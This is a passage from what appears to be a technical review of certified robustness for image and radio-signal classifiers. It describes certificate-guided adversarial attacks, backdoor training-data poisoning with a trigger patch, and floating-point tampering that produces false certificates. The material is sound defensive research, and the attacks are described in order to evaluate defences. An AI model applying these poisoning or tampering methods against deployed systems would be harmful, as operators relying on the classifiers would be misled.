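1. While the label is still correct, the attacker moves the input in the direction that most reduces the lead of the top class. Each step is longer than the certified radius, up to a maximum step size, because no point inside the radius can have a different label.
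2. Once the label is wrong, the attacker computes a certificate for the wrong label. Every point within that radius is also misclassified, so the attacker can safely move back towards the original image by almost that distance, and then repeat the calculation.

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the new attack succeeded on 91% of images, with a median perturbation of 0.83. PGD succeeded on 92%, with a median of 0.92, and took four times as long. For a radio attacker, the smaller perturbation would save about 0.9 dB of power. On ImageNet, the median was 1.14 for the new attack and 2.05 for PGD, a difference of about 5 dB, but the new attack succeeded on only 63% of images and PGD on 82%. The medians cover only successful attacks, so part of the ImageNet difference may come from the new attack failing on harder images.

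The attack makes it easier to fool a classifier with perturbations larger than the certified radius, but it does not break the guarantee within that radius. On CIFAR-10, its perturbations were typically 56% larger than the radius. The paper recommends keeping both the certificates and the vote shares secret, since anyone who knows the shares and σ can compute the radius. A radio attacker would rarely see the certificates or the vote shares, but one with a copy of the network can compute both without access to the receiver.

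Large perturbations can also produce wrong answers with valid certificates of their own, which *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) calls "spoofed".

### Tampering before deployment

An attacker can also tamper with training. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker trains into a network and later triggers with a particular pattern in the input. Lorenz and colleagues used backdoors to make certification fail. In their indirect attack, they put a white 4 × 4 pixel patch in the corner of some images, gave those images random labels, and added them to the training set. The poisoned images amounted to 1% of the clean ones. Because the labels contradict each other, the network cannot learn a confident answer when the patch is present.

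One experiment tested this on a digit classifier trained with a certified method. For changes of up to 0.02 per pixel, a verifier could certify 97.2% of clean test images, compared with 97.3% without the attack, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the problem. With the patch, the verifier could certify only 33.8%. Across all the experiments, certified robustness fell by as much as 95 percentage points.

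The attack was much less effective at stopping certification for changes of up to 0.05, where the verifier still certified 93.6% of images with the patch. But these networks' average accuracy on such images was only 8.8%, so many of those certificates were probably for wrong labels. Existing backdoor defences helped little.

The patch changes 16 pixels by up to 1 each, far more than the certificates cover, so it does not contradict them. But it shows that certified accuracy on a clean test set is a poor guide to how a network with a hidden trigger will behave. These experiments used images. In radio, an attacker might transmit signals containing a trigger while an engineer collects training data, or supply poisoned updates to a network that many devices train together, a risk that Liu, Zheng and colleagues also describe.

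Whoever supplies the network can also exploit rounding. The smoothing theorem assumes exact real numbers, but a computer rounds each result to a limited number of digits. Voráček and Hein built a tiny classifier that checks whether subtracting a fixed number a from the input and adding it back returns exactly the same value. Inputs the computer produced by adding noise to a almost always pass, but only 46% of those produced by adding noise to 0 do. With a = 210/255 and 100,000 samples, smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around a, even though 0 is only 0.82 away and has a different label.

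They extended the trick to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, all of which received a certified radius of 3 despite having an adversarial example within a distance of 1. For ordinary networks, they found that a corrected procedure gave substantially the same certificates as the usual one. The correction adds almost no overhead when the inputs take a limited set of values, as pixels do. It should also suit radio if the receiver adds the noise directly to the integers from its analogue-to-digital converter.

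Rounding errors can also make deterministic certificates false. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found false certificates for three image networks produced in the ordinary way, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search at the radii used in practice found none. Murray then added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit network and cancelled it in the next layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but the large numbers magnify the rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 test images at a radius of 0.3, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. When the CIFAR-10 network was altered in the same way, at least 370 of its certificates (7.9%) were false.

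Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, misled every verifier they tested with networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic on the machine where they run. Rounding can also matter without such tampering. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found adversarial examples inside certified radii for more than half of random linear classifiers, and for 15% of attempts on a digit network, when the attacker had to stay within the radius only as ordinary software calculates it. Murray's certifier accounts for rounding and takes milliseconds per input, so the problem is solvable for small networks. The main danger for a receiver is a tampered network from an untrusted supplier.

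### The running cost

A window of 128 samples at one million samples a second lasts 128 microseconds. If the receiver certifies every window as it arrives and evaluates the network 10,000 times per window, it must run about 78 million evaluations a second, or one every 12.8 nanoseconds.

VT-CNN2 has 2.8 million weights and uses each at least once per evaluation. The receiver must therefore do at least 220 trillion multiplications a second, and more in practice because convolutional layers reuse their weights. If each multiplication used one picojoule, the arithmetic alone would consume 220 watts. A processor that ran the network once every 0.1 milliseconds would take a second to compute one certificate, and about 7,800 windows would arrive in that time.

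As Cullen and colleagues note, the evaluations are independent, so they can run on many processors, each of which needs to hold only one copy of the network. That shortens the delay but doesn't reduce the energy. Using fewer votes reduces both. Using 100 unanimous votes instead of 10,000 takes a hundredth of the computation, but the radius falls from 3.2σ to 1.5σ, which lowers the certified PSR by 6.6 dB. The certificate then holds only if the attacker is at least 34 times as far from the receiver as the sender is, instead of 16 times (for n = 2). A receiver could also certify only some windows, such as one at the start of each transmission, but an attacker could then perturb the others.

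### Does certification amount to security?

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, mainly because an attacked input can also have a certificate, as described earlier. They conclude that a user currently learns something reliable only when an input has no certificate. They add that attackers need not keep to the certified norm, and that a published certificate helps attackers.

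Cullen and colleagues point out that an ℓ2 radius of 2 means little by itself, because all the clean examples in a dataset might lie within that distance of each other, or none might. Researchers rarely compare how much computation different methods need, and they test mostly on a few standard image collections. Certification software is still at an early stage, and Cullen and colleagues suggest learning from OpenDP, a project that checks both code and proofs for data-privacy tools. Without such work, they expect "security theater", in which users trust the word "guarantee" and neglect other protections.

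They respond to the objection that a partial guarantee is still better than none by arguing that a false sense of security could cancel the benefit. That is a prediction about how users behave, which the paper does not measure. The technical argument is stronger, but it depends on the attack budget being unknown. The distances above suggest that enforcing a budget is realistic on a controlled site but much less so in a public place.

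Two surveys from 2026 question how well certified defences apply to wireless systems. Liu, Zheng and colleagues write that the applicability of certification to changing channels "remains limited", and that certified defences typically cover only small perturbations. In *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues write that the assumptions behind smoothing, Lipschitz bounds and convex relaxations "rarely hold end-to-end" in wireless systems. Channels fade, bandwidth varies, and protocols adapt by retransmitting or changing the data rate. Physical limits such as transmit power and bandwidth, rather than an abstract norm, constrain the attacker.

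A certificate for a window that has already arrived stays valid when the channel changes. The change affects how much transmit power the certificate covers and how many future windows will be certified. The complaint that norms are abstract is also less convincing for the ℓ2 norm, because it measures energy. Zhang, Liang and colleagues propose defining the allowed perturbations by measures that include error vector magnitude, a standard radio measure of how far received symbols lie from their ideal positions. Expressed as a root-mean-square ratio, error vector magnitude is a relative ℓ2 norm, and a value of −24 dB corresponds to a ratio of 6.3%.

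The main proposal is to tie certificates to an operating envelope, a stated range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. The receiver would monitor quantities such as the SNR and its own workload, and use a table or a simple predictor to decide whether a certificate is valid and what to do if it isn't. Suppose a factory ensures that strangers stay at least 500 metres from its receiver and use equipment no more powerful than its own. At −24 dB and n = 2, the certificate covers their attacks if the legitimate sender is within 32 metres. A 20 dB margin for fading reduces this to 3 metres. With n = 3.5 for both paths, the limits are 103 and 28 metres. Outside these conditions, the receiver would treat its answers as uncertified.

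The survey describes this as a research direction and does not test it. It also suggests attaching certificates to the receiver's outputs, such as ones based on calibrated uncertainty estimates or disagreement between decoders. Neither is a proof, so a system that used them would need to label them differently from proven certificates. Attaching proven certificates conflicts with the advice in *Et Tu Certifications* to keep them secret, unless only trusted parts of the system can read them.

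When no certificate is available, the receiver could request a retransmission, switch to a simpler classifier, or alert an operator. Retransmission gives it a fresh signal and perhaps a better channel, but *Toward Reliable Semantic Communication* (2026) points out that it adds traffic and a round-trip delay. It also requires a cooperative sender, which a receiver monitoring unknown transmitters doesn't have. An attacker who can perturb the first transmission may also be able to perturb the second, so the receiver needs a limit on attempts and a safe action to take when it reaches that limit.
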